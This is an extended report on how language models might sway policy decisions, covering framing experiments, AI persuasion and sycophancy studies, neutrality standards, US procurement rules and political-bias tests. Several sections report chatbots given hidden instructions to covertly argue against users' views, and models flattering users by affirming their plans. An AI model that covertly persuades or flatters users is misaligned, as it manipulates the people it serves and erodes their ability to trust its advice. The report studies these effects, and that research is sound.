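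When the options were framed as gains, a clear majority chose the certain one in all three scenarios. When the same options were framed as losses, respondents split fairly evenly in two scenarios, and a small majority preferred the gamble in the third. The wording was the only factor with a consistent effect. Highly qualified people were about as susceptible to framing as less qualified people.

These effects were weaker than in the disease problem, where most people reverse their choice. The same respondents showed no significant framing effect on an older question about the trade-off between unemployment and inflation, although earlier researchers had found one. So wording may influence decisions less in economic briefings than in briefings about deaths. Kuehnhanss and colleagues also cite a review of 136 framing studies, which suggested that experts are somewhat less susceptible to framing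 than students, though not immune.

Public-health officials are the experts whose work most resembles the disease problem. Kahneman wrote that Tversky had tried the problem on a group of them and found the usual framing effect. When Tversky pointed out the inconsistency, they responded with "embarrassed silence". Gaines (2025), who recounts this in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, wondered whether the effect would persist in a real epidemic. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine being in charge of their state's pandemic policy, with 600 deaths a week at stake.

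The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 percentage points and not statistically significant. People who have spent months arguing about a real disease may pay more attention to the numbers than to the words, although the gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID. That larger gap is weak evidence against this explanation, because the subgroup is small. Another possible reason for the small overall gap is that Gaines wrote "200 of those 600 people" in the version about lives saved, which made the arithmetic easier to see.

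Most of the other researchers who repeated the disease problem in 2020 found the effect, but none found one as large as in 1981. In 2014, a joint project by 36 research teams had estimated it at between 53% and 67% of its original size. A government should probably expect wording to affect choices, but by less than it did in 1981.

Another objection to the original experiment is that the certain option mentions either the 200 people who live or the 400 who die, never both, so readers may be responding to missing information. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, found that such mismatches explain part of the effect. DeKay repeated the work in 2026 with 1,697 Americans and found that some of the effect persists when both descriptions are complete. Both parts of the effect matter for briefings, because a page that covers four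 options will usually describe each one incompletely.

All these decisions were hypothetical, and the politicians' answers had no electoral consequences. Kuehnhanss and colleagues point to one real case, a Swiss referendum in which other researchers found an equivalence framing effect in actual votes. That evidence is about citizens, but it makes framing effects harder to dismiss as an artefact of questionnaires.

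### When a chatbot argues for a policy

Besides swapping "saved" for "die", a language model can select facts and answer objections, and its user may never know that it favours one side. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports two sets of experiments in which Democrats and Republicans talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. Some formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics, and others divided up a budget. Both the opinions and the budgets moved towards the model's slant, whichever party the person supported.

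The budget task is fairly close to government work. The opinion task is less so, because ministers usually already have a view on the subject, as do their parties.

Newer models are very good at persuading people when told to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses. They also raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

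The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and length. Speed gives no advantage in a briefing, because the reader sees only the finished page. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

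In all these studies, people had agreed to a conversation about the topic. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects have not shown up outside such studies. The best test of why is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they divided the users at random into three groups:

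- One group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- Another got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so only when the topic came up naturally.
- The last group used the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

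Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the margin of error included zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But a lack of exposure explains only part of the result. Assignment to this chatbot raised the share of people who met its argument at least once by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was roughly:

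0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation.

A slanted model could still do harm in government. When an official asks for options on welfare reform, the whole draft is about the disputed policy, so the slant can enter from the start. It can also be as hard to notice as it was in the covert condition.

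A smaller test within the same study comes closer to this situation. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They gave it hidden instructions to present social media more positively to half of the participants and to give the other half a balanced account. The positive version shifted views by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments on basic income and nearly half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, the shift was still 0.101. The participants were voters with no decision to make, but this result is probably a better starting point for thinking about briefings than 1 point or 21.

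Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. An official who chats with a model might also notice bias, but a minister who sees only the finished paragraph has much less evidence to judge by.

### Advice from a model that has no side to win for

Most officials use models that nobody has told to argue for a position. A bigger worry with these models is sycophancy, since a model that agrees with everyone could push people with opposite leanings further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments, redistribution and support for public policies. Each participant read about a decision, said which way they were leaning, and then made a final choice, some after chatting with a model.

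The model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning. Even so, the chats narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, though 82.3% of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the gap would grow.

When the researchers made the model even more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less, but it was no wider than without any chat. They explain this by suggesting that people learn something from the model and discount its flattery. This fits with the findings that choices converged more when the model gave more facts and opposing arguments, and that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

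This is good news about sycophancy, but it is little evidence about slant. Suppose one councillor wants to spend £20 per household on flood defences and another wants to spend £60. After talking to a model that favours spending, they choose £50 and £55. The gap between them has fallen from £40 to £5, while their average has risen from £40 to £52.50. In the experiment, this would count as convergence, even though the model's preference caused it. Conlon and Schwardmann could check accuracy for tasks with a correct answer, where the chats improved it by 0.12 standard deviations, but no such check exists for how much a city ought to spend.

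Readers also need to know which slant to discount. The participants knew their own leaning and could suspect that the model's output was slanted toward it, but a mayor who never sees the official's prompt can't make the same correction.

Advice does not always have a detectable effect on decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Average donations were £25.80 among people who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, £28.30 among those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 among those who discussed it with nobody. The differences were not statistically significant.

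People nevertheless rated the AI advice as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advice. They also recognised that it was more sycophantic. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

The study is weak evidence that AI advice never affects generosity. The £4.60 gap between the AI group and the group without advice is consistent with no effect or with a modest fall in donations. The researchers had not told ChatGPT to favour the charity or the participant, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' system was meant to raise money. This contrast suggests that a model's goal matters more than how trustworthy people find it.

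When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly what to do with the £97, it gave all of it to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation with participants, it suggested giving an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A government that tested a model's values with direct questions might therefore misjudge the advice its officials receive.

### Following a model when it is wrong

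Officials also use models for questions with a right answer, such as who qualifies for a benefit, which makes the danger easier to measure. In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, and 94 of them saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong.

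| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Good chatbot suggestions helped caseworkers a lot, and even a mediocre chatbot helped a little on average. But on easy questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds, even though they had an average of four years' experience.

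The caseworkers also ignored much of the good advice. Even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 22% without it. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The same caseworkers seem to need opposite warnings, one against trusting the tool too much and one against trusting it too little.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, distinguish two ways officials might misuse an algorithm's advice. Automation bias means relying on the advice too heavily, even when other information contradicts it. Selective adherence means following the advice when it fits what the official already believes, such as a stereotype about a group of claimants, and ignoring it otherwise.

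The caseworkers' errors on easy questions look like automation bias, but their neglect of good advice on hard ones doesn't, so a general tendency to defer to machines can't explain both. The trial didn't record what the caseworkers believed beforehand, so it can't be used to test for selective adherence.

In policy drafting, selective adherence could be the more serious problem. A minister who wants the embankment may accept a model's draft supporting it without question, and send back a draft supporting the pumps for more work. The model would then have little influence on the minister's view, but the minister could present that view as the result of analysis. An experiment that measured only whether drafts change minds would not detect this.

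A slanted frame is also harder to correct than a wrong benefit rule. Gosciak and colleagues could ask auditors which answers were right, but nobody can mark the phrase "managed retreat" or a 20-year horizon as incorrect in the same way. An official who accepts one may therefore never get the feedback that teaches people when to distrust a tool.

### How a minister's office differs from a survey

Survey respondents usually decide alone, whereas a minister hears from officials, political advisers and outside groups. If one of them has a slant, another can point it out. But this works only if their errors differ. Suppose three advisers estimate the benefits of an embankment, and one is £6 million too high, one £5 million too low and one £1 million too low. Their average is right. If all three start from the same model's draft, which is £6 million too high, and none of them corrects it, their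 average is also £6 million too high.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, looked at how people combine several sources. In an online game, 69 participants played a city manager making forecasts. They gave a first estimate, saw advice and then gave a final one. When the advice came from two AI systems, participants kept about a third of the weight on their own estimate and divided the rest between the systems. So a manager who first expected £3 million of flood damage, and then heard £6 million from both, would end up at about:

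(1/3 × £3 million) + (2/3 × £6 million) = £5 million

This is sensible if the two systems are independent, but if they are two products built on the same model, the manager has counted the same source twice.

Liu and Sinchaisri also show that an adviser who can predict the chatbot's answer has a reason to distort the advice. Suppose an official believes the damage will be £4 million and knows that the minister's chatbot will estimate £6 million. If the minister averages the two figures, the official can bring the average to £4 million by reporting £2 million. But if the minister doesn't consult the chatbot, the minister has only the £2 million figure, which is half what the official believes. In the game, a simple correction of this kind reduced the average error but didn't remove it. It is not known whether real civil servants do this, but the incentive grows as more ministers check their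 advice with a chatbot.

Party commitments should limit how much a draft's framing can influence a decision. A minister whose party has promised not to raise taxes is unlikely to drop the promise because of how a draft is worded. In the basic income study, the open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people with strong initial views, though this depended on the method of analysis. But commitments do not protect against every frame. When Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians about government intervention in the economy, 66% of supporters and 70% of opponents chose the plan labelled as the status quo. Framing may also have more influence on the many decisions for which the party has no position, such as the height of an embankment.

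Time pressure probably strengthens framing effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison with students, who could open cards with more information before choosing. Decisions made after opening no cards or one card differed by 19 points between the gain and loss wordings, while decisions made after opening more cards showed no clear difference. The students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may already have been more careful people, so the result doesn't establish that reading more reduces framing effects. If it does, a minister who has time only for the summary is more exposed to its wording than one who reads further.

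Finally, an office may use one model every day for years, and no study here lasted long enough to show whether that would strengthen or weaken the effect of framing. Velez and colleagues found no sign that the effect of covert arguments grew over eight weeks, but the average participant saw the argument only two or three times. A housing minister might read that many drafts on rent control in a week. Frequent use could also teach people to recognise a model's habits, as Conlon and Schwardmann suspect it does with flattery.

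### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have given real policymakers forecasts, scenarios or policy options drafted by a language model with deliberately varied framing. The studies of politicians used short problems written by researchers, and the studies of AI advice used members of the public or caseworkers. Researchers' framing affects politicians, so it is reasonable to suspect that a model's framing would affect ministers, but any estimate of the effect's size in a working office would be a guess.

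The experiment would be simple. Researchers could randomly give each official one of two accurate drafts, such as the one that recommends the pumps or the one that recommends the embankment. Officials would choose an option and list any further information they wanted. Some would decide alone and others after talking to colleagues, which would show how much discussion in a normal office corrects the draft's influence. A second pair of drafts should leave out the recommendation, to separate its effect from that of the wording.

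The main obstacle is finding enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that choose the embankment after reading each draft. If the drafts had as large an effect as the wording of the disease problem had on politicians (41% against 80%), 21 people in each group would be enough. If the true shares were 50% and 60%, the difference would still be large enough to change many decisions, but each group would need about 385 people. The total of 770 is far more than the 440 politicians Sheffer and Loewen managed to recruit. Governments could find participants more easily than academics, since Britain's Redbox alone had more than 6,000 users.

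## What would count as a neutral draft?

If wording can sway ministers, governments have good reason to want drafts that don't favour a side. But people apply at least six standards of neutrality, and each would produce a different briefing.

The minimum wage is a useful test because people dispute both the evidence and the values involved. Suppose a government is considering a rise from $12 an hour to $15. Its economists expect 1 million workers to gain an average of $2,000 a year, and between 10,000 and 60,000 people to lose their jobs. One party wants $15, the other wants to keep $12, and the minister has asked for a one-page briefing.

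### Equal space, the midpoint and the experts

Under a rule of equal space, the briefing would give four sentences to the case for $15 and four to the case against. Broadcasters often follow this rule, and the *Washington Post*'s chatbot test used a version of it. The rule is easy to check and stops a draft from ignoring one side. However, it gives weak arguments as much room as strong ones, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn that this can mislead readers about which views are credible. If a lobby group claimed that the rise would destroy 2 million jobs, equal space would give that claim as much room as the economists' estimate. The rule also assumes that there are only two sides, so it leaves out people who would rather top up low pay through the tax system.

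A briefing at the political midpoint would recommend $13.50. Researchers rely on this standard when they put models on a left–right scale and treat the middle as unbiased. It also appeals to coalition governments, which need something both parties can accept. But Fisher and colleagues point out that moderate views are a political position too, and supporters of $15 and of $12 would both consider $13.50 wrong. A party can also gain by exaggerating its demand. If the party that wants $15 asks for $20, the midpoint moves to $16, which is more than it originally wanted.

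Treating the present $12 wage as the default is also a position, even if the drafter does it to avoid choosing a number. If prices rise by 3% a year and the wage stays at $12, in five years it will buy only what $10.35 buys today, so doing nothing gradually cuts real pay. Fisher and colleagues argue more generally that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Even a bare fact can favour the status quo. In their example, someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and replying that the current share is 30% may seem to endorse 30%. Grok and Mistral rejected most Swiss referendum proposals from both left and right, so they might look neutral on a test of party loyalty, but not to anyone who wanted change.

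A briefing that followed expert evidence would report the economists' estimates and leave out claims that the evidence contradicts. The Decoder relied on this standard when it objected to the newspaper's test. The standard is right for estimating job losses, but it can't produce a recommendation. One million workers would each gain $2,000 a year, or $2 billion in total. That is $200,000 for each lost job if 10,000 jobs are lost, and about $33,000 if 60,000 are lost. Someone who thinks losing a job is as bad as losing $50,000 a year should therefore support the rise if 10,000 jobs would be lost and oppose it if 60,000 would be.

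Better evidence could narrow the range of estimated job losses, but it couldn't show whether $50,000 is the right figure. If the briefing concludes only that "the evidence supports $15", it presents a political choice as a technical one. *Navigating value tensions in the use of AI for policy preparation* (Mieras, 2025), a Dutch master's thesis, lists "depoliticisation" among the serious risks of using AI for this work.

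### Agreement with the public

Frazier and Reddie would compare models with the public. They call their measure "public reasoning fidelity", and for employment policy it would work roughly like this:

1. Congress creates a commission within the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The commission sets up a committee for each area of government work, because a model might match the public on wages but not on policing.
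2. The employment committee writes hypothetical cases and keeps them secret until the test. For each case, it collects the facts, explains the jargon and sets out the competing arguments.
3. The commission draws a panel of citizens by lot so that it mirrors the relevant population. The panel studies the material, makes a decision and gives its reasons.
4. The models receive the same material and do the same task.
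5. The committee compares each model with the panel on its decision and on whether its reasoning reflects the same concerns and priorities.
6. Agencies give a significant preference to the model that comes closest, though they may decide that a difference from the public is justified.

Comparing reasons matters because a model could agree with the panel by accident. Suppose the panel chooses $15 because it thinks full-time work should cover the rent, and a model chooses $15 because that wage would cut welfare spending. They would disagree on the next case, perhaps a cut in housing benefit. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) offers some support for comparing reasons, because it found that, in one of the areas it covers, models could make similarly accurate decisions while differing greatly in how well they followed an organisation's own way of reasoning.

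Frazier and Reddie raise the main objections themselves. The public is sometimes wrong, and the measure rewards similarity rather than quality, so a model that reasoned to a better answer would lose points. AI companies would also train their models to score well, perhaps instead of making them reason better. Keeping the cases secret should help, but companies could still learn what earns points from the published results of earlier rounds.

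On technical subjects, a lay panel will tend to follow the expert explanation it finds most persuasive. The score would then partly measure agreement with the committee that wrote the panel's material. If that committee described the lost jobs vividly but mentioned the pay rises in a footnote, both the panel and a "faithful" model might oppose the rise.

The public is also divided on many questions. If half the panel wants $15 and half wants $12, the average is $13.50, which nobody on the panel chose. For subjects such as abortion and immigration, Frazier and Reddie therefore propose testing instead whether a model can represent each side's reasoning fairly. That is sensible, but it stops using agreement with the public as the standard on the questions where ministers most need a neutral draft. Comparing models with panels seems more useful for revealing unusual priorities. If a model repeatedly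 put employers' paperwork ahead of workers' pay and no panel did, an agency would want to know that before buying the model.

### All reasonable views, or openly stated values

Instead of choosing one view, a briefing could include every reasonable one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model could reflect a variety of values:

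- An "Overton pluralistic" model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.)
- A "steerable" model faithfully answers from whichever perspective the user specifies.
- A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

The third kind is useful for simulating a survey but not for writing a single briefing. If 60% of voters favoured $15, the model would recommend $15 in six drafts out of ten, and the minister's advice would depend on which draft the model happened to produce.

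Steering has a stronger democratic case, since civil servants are supposed to serve the elected government. A minister could tell the model to give most weight to the lowest-paid workers, and everyone who saw the instruction would know whose value it was. Unlike sycophancy, this follows an explicit instruction. But Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can produce stereotypes, so "Write as a conservative" might yield a draft that doesn't match any conservative minister's views. Steering also isn't neutral between the minister and the opposition.

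An Overton pluralistic briefing might cover a $15 minimum wage, a smaller rise, a lower rate for teenagers, no change, and abolition. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Somebody still has to decide what share is "significant". If 8% of voters want abolition, it would have enough support under a 5% threshold but not a 10% one. Stating how much support or evidence each view has would reduce false balance, though the researchers found that the models of the time struggled to do this. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method of training for such breadth that works even for a single small model. The main practical difficulty is length, because five options with a fair case for each will hardly fit on one page.

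The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set a similar standard for human advisers in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An "issue advocate" narrows a decision-maker's choice towards one option, while an "honest broker" clarifies the choice and tries to widen it. If a visitor asks where to eat, the advocate names a restaurant and the broker describes the places to eat in town. A broker who learned that the minister wanted to help poor families would add a tax credit for low-paid workers, even if neither party was campaigning for one. Brokers also have to select, since nobody can describe every possible policy, but they at least start from the minister's aim rather than the parties' positions.

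The sixth standard is to state the values behind a recommendation. Fisher and colleagues call a related technique "output transparency", in which a label or explanation tells the reader how an answer is slanted. It can be combined with two of the other standards:

> We expect 1 million workers to gain about $2,000 a year each, and 10,000 to 60,000 people to lose their jobs. The options include $15, $13.50, $12 and a tax credit. We recommend $15 over $12 if you think losing a job is no worse than losing $33,000 a year. If you think it is worse than losing $200,000 a year, we recommend keeping $12. Between those values, the answer depends on how many people would lose their jobs.

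This draft uses expert evidence for the estimates, a range of views for the options and a stated value for the recommendation. It is probably about as neutral as a short briefing can be, but it still contains an unstated judgment, because the calculation includes the workers' $2 billion and leaves out the employers and customers who would pay it. Drafters can disclose only the values they notice, and Fisher and colleagues report that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias.

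### Can neutrality be a matter of degree?

Fisher and colleagues argue that full political neutrality is impossible. Neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility, so it can't be neutral towards people who reject them. Taking the centre ground or doing nothing is also a political position. No one could confirm that a draft was neutral either, because its consequences and the drafter's intentions are uncertain. Language models add technical obstacles. Their training involves human judgments. Their replies also depend partly on chance, so a model that is balanced on average can still write a slanted page.

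They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it can be a matter of degree. They propose eight techniques, which would give an official quite different help with the minimum wage:

| Technique | What the official would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | No help |
| Avoidance | Facts about the wage, but no view on the rise | May seem to endorse $12 |
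| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Long, and somebody must define "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | An answer with its slant labelled | The slant can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whatever the official's politics | Everyone may get the same slant |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that mirrors the official's politics | Reinforces existing beliefs |
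| System transparency | Documents describing the model's general slants | Reveals slants without removing them |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different slants | Contradictory answers |

Some of the eight approximations conflict with each other. For example, uniform neutrality means ignoring the user's politics, while reflective neutrality means copying them. A government therefore has to decide which kind of neutrality it wants before it can ask for more of it. Uniform neutrality seems better suited to a civil service that works for one party after another. Diversity would be hard to obtain at present because most leading models lean the same way.

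Fisher and colleagues also suggest a "political nutrition label" for each model. The label would differ by country and show the model's slant on separate scales, such as economic and social policy, along with possible sources of that slant, such as the training data. This would help a government choose a supplier, although the researchers leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

### What American agencies must buy

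The United States has made neutrality a condition of purchase. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies to buy only language models that developers have built in line with two principles:

- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
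- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order combines expert evidence with openly stated values. Companies can meet the disclosure requirement by sharing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). If an agency ends a contract because a company broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the company pays for removing the model.

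The order's definition of neutrality is not very neutral. The only dogma it names is one the president's party opposes, and it counts concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of that dogma. A model that avoided these subjects in a briefing on pay gaps might satisfy the second principle by breaking the first, because research on discrimination is part of the evidence. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

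The ban on built-in judgments also covers only intentional ones, so it misses any lean that tuning produces by accident.

In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out what agencies must do to carry out the order in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo restates the order's two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put both principles into new contracts for language models, and amend existing contracts where practicable. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it there too. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

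Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback. They may also ask for more, including the results of bias tests and the system prompt's instructions for questions that are open to interpretation. This optional information is the most relevant for a tool that drafts policy.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors evaluate themselves, that the memo sets no minimum level of detail for their documents, and that the phrase "to the extent practicable" lets existing contracts avoid the requirements. She notes that the government kept expanding its use of Grok after civil society groups had presented examples of conspiratorial answers. She also complains that feedback goes to the vendor rather than the government. This is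 only partly right, because agencies must have their own reporting process, though the memo doesn't require them to publish the reports.

The two documents also set no pass mark. Frazier and Reddie note that it is unclear how skewed a model's answers must be before an agency should reject it. When models disagree about a $25 minimum wage, as they did in *PoliticsBench*, an official can't tell from the memo whether any of them has broken the rule.

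The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since softened the requirement in its own contracts. An early draft of its standard clause banned intentionally encoding ideological judgments. The law firm Baker Botts complained that the draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. The June 2026 draft, summarised by Venable (2026), specified that the ban covered the choice of training data, tuning and system prompts. A contractors' group, CGP (2026), replied that most of its members build on other companies' models and cannot generally guarantee neutrality.

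GSA dropped the ban from the final clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause expressly covers AI-enabled document tools, which many officials use for drafting. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

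In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomes the change as an admission that the earlier requirement was unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that people could interpret "ideological content" very differently. Suppose a draft on the minimum wage mentions, though the official didn't ask, that most of the workers who would gain are women. One tester might consider this a relevant fact and another might consider it ideology.

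The executive order remains in force, and other agencies have followed it more closely. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates for both principles and reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Rules for the people who draft

A government can also regulate how officials use a model, whatever its slant. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, start from the assumption that no part of processing policy information is neutral. The three researchers, from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, propose five principles:

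- Control: officials choose the model and its tasks deliberately, and remain able to do the work without it.
- Rigour: they treat its output as unverified until they have checked it against original sources.
- Accountability: a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- Fairness: at every stage, officials identify who or what the model has under-represented, and look for it elsewhere.
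- Transparency: they disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance than if it only improved the grammar.

These principles avoid the American difficulty of defining ideology, and they wouldn't need replacing after a change of government. But there is no penalty for breaking them, and nobody has tested whether officials who follow them write better briefings.

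Disclosing a model's role may be less useful than expected. Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice and disclose that a model helped to collect and synthesise their sources, criticised parts of the text, wrote the first draft of the summary table and helped with the final edit. That is far more than the British Ministry of Defence could provide about its policy documents, but a reader still can't tell which sources the model left out. A minister who read a similar note on a briefing would know to be careful but not what to check.

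Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, gives American agencies more specific advice. Staff should ask the model for competing schools of thought, and for serious objections before it reaches a conclusion. They should avoid prompts that contain the desired answer, and reviewers should see the prompts along with the output.

### Which rules would catch a missing option?

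Suppose that the minister wants to help poor families, and the model's draft accurately describes $15, $13.50 and $12 but never mentions a tax credit. Few of these rules would reveal the gap:

| Rule | Would it catch the missing tax credit? |
|---|---|
| Equal space | No, because both parties get their half of the page |
| Political midpoint | No, because it only considers wage levels |
| Expert evidence | Only if someone asks the experts what else would help poor families |
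| Public reasoning fidelity | Unlikely, unless the committee includes it in the material or the panel raises it |
| All reasonable views | Yes, if the question is how to help poor families; probably not if it is whether to raise the wage |
| Honest broker | Yes, if the drafter knows about tax credits |
| Stated values | No, unless the draft also lists the options it rejected |
| American order, memo and GSA clause | Unlikely, because they focus on bias in what a model writes |
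| CRAFT | Yes, if officials follow the fairness principle and look beyond the model |

The fairness principle helps most here because it directs officials to look for what the model left out. The other CRAFT principles would help little. An official could check every sentence against its source, sign the briefing and disclose the use of AI, and the briefing would still omit the tax credit.

Ascher advises agencies not to use a model's work when checking it would take as much effort as doing it themselves. A lawyer can check whether a proposed rule fits one court decision, but checking it against every relevant decision is harder. Lists of options pose the same problem. Checking the three wage levels is quick, but finding out whether a fourth option is missing requires searching for options again.

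For an important decision, that second search is worth the time. A colleague who knows the minister's aim but hasn't seen the model's draft could take half an hour to list ways to help poor families. People affected by the policy could also point out missing options, as Fourie and colleagues hope they will, but only if the government publishes the list before the minister decides.

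## How can embedded values be detected?

Loaded words and unstated priorities are hard to spot in a single draft because the draft doesn't show what else the model could have written. Officials can get something to compare it with by changing the request, asking other models, or showing the draft to people who disagree with each other. Searching for options a second time can reveal a missing option, but not a loaded word or an unstated priority.

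### Mirrored prompts

Mirrored prompts are two requests that differ only in the political side or value they favour. For a briefing on housing, an official could use them like this:

1. Ask the model for the best case for a cap on rents.
2. Ask for the best case against the cap, in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second.
3. Compare the two answers for depth, evidence and hedging.

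One way to detect embedded values is to ask a model to argue for and then against a policy, such as a rent cap, and compare the two answers. If one answer is three confident paragraphs and the other is a few apologetic bullet points, the model is treating the two sides differently. This comparison misses anything absent from both answers, such as how a cap would affect people who haven't yet moved to the city. It also can't show which side the model would take if nobody asked it to take one.

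Anthropic tests its own models this way. The version in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) has 1,350 mirrored pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The requests include evaluating evidence, writing persuasive essays and telling funny stories. A model judge, which is a language model that scores other models' output, checks three things:

- Even-handedness: whether the two answers in a pair are similarly detailed, helpful and well supported.
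- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side's arguments.
- Refusals: whether the model declines the request.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. A model with a high score can still write one-sided answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers, though this isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the requests asked for persuasion.

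Anthropic's later scores are mostly higher. *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two September models gives 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, failures fell from about 69 to 23. The improvement was in funny stories and requests to persuade the user, which matter less to a government than evaluating evidence does.

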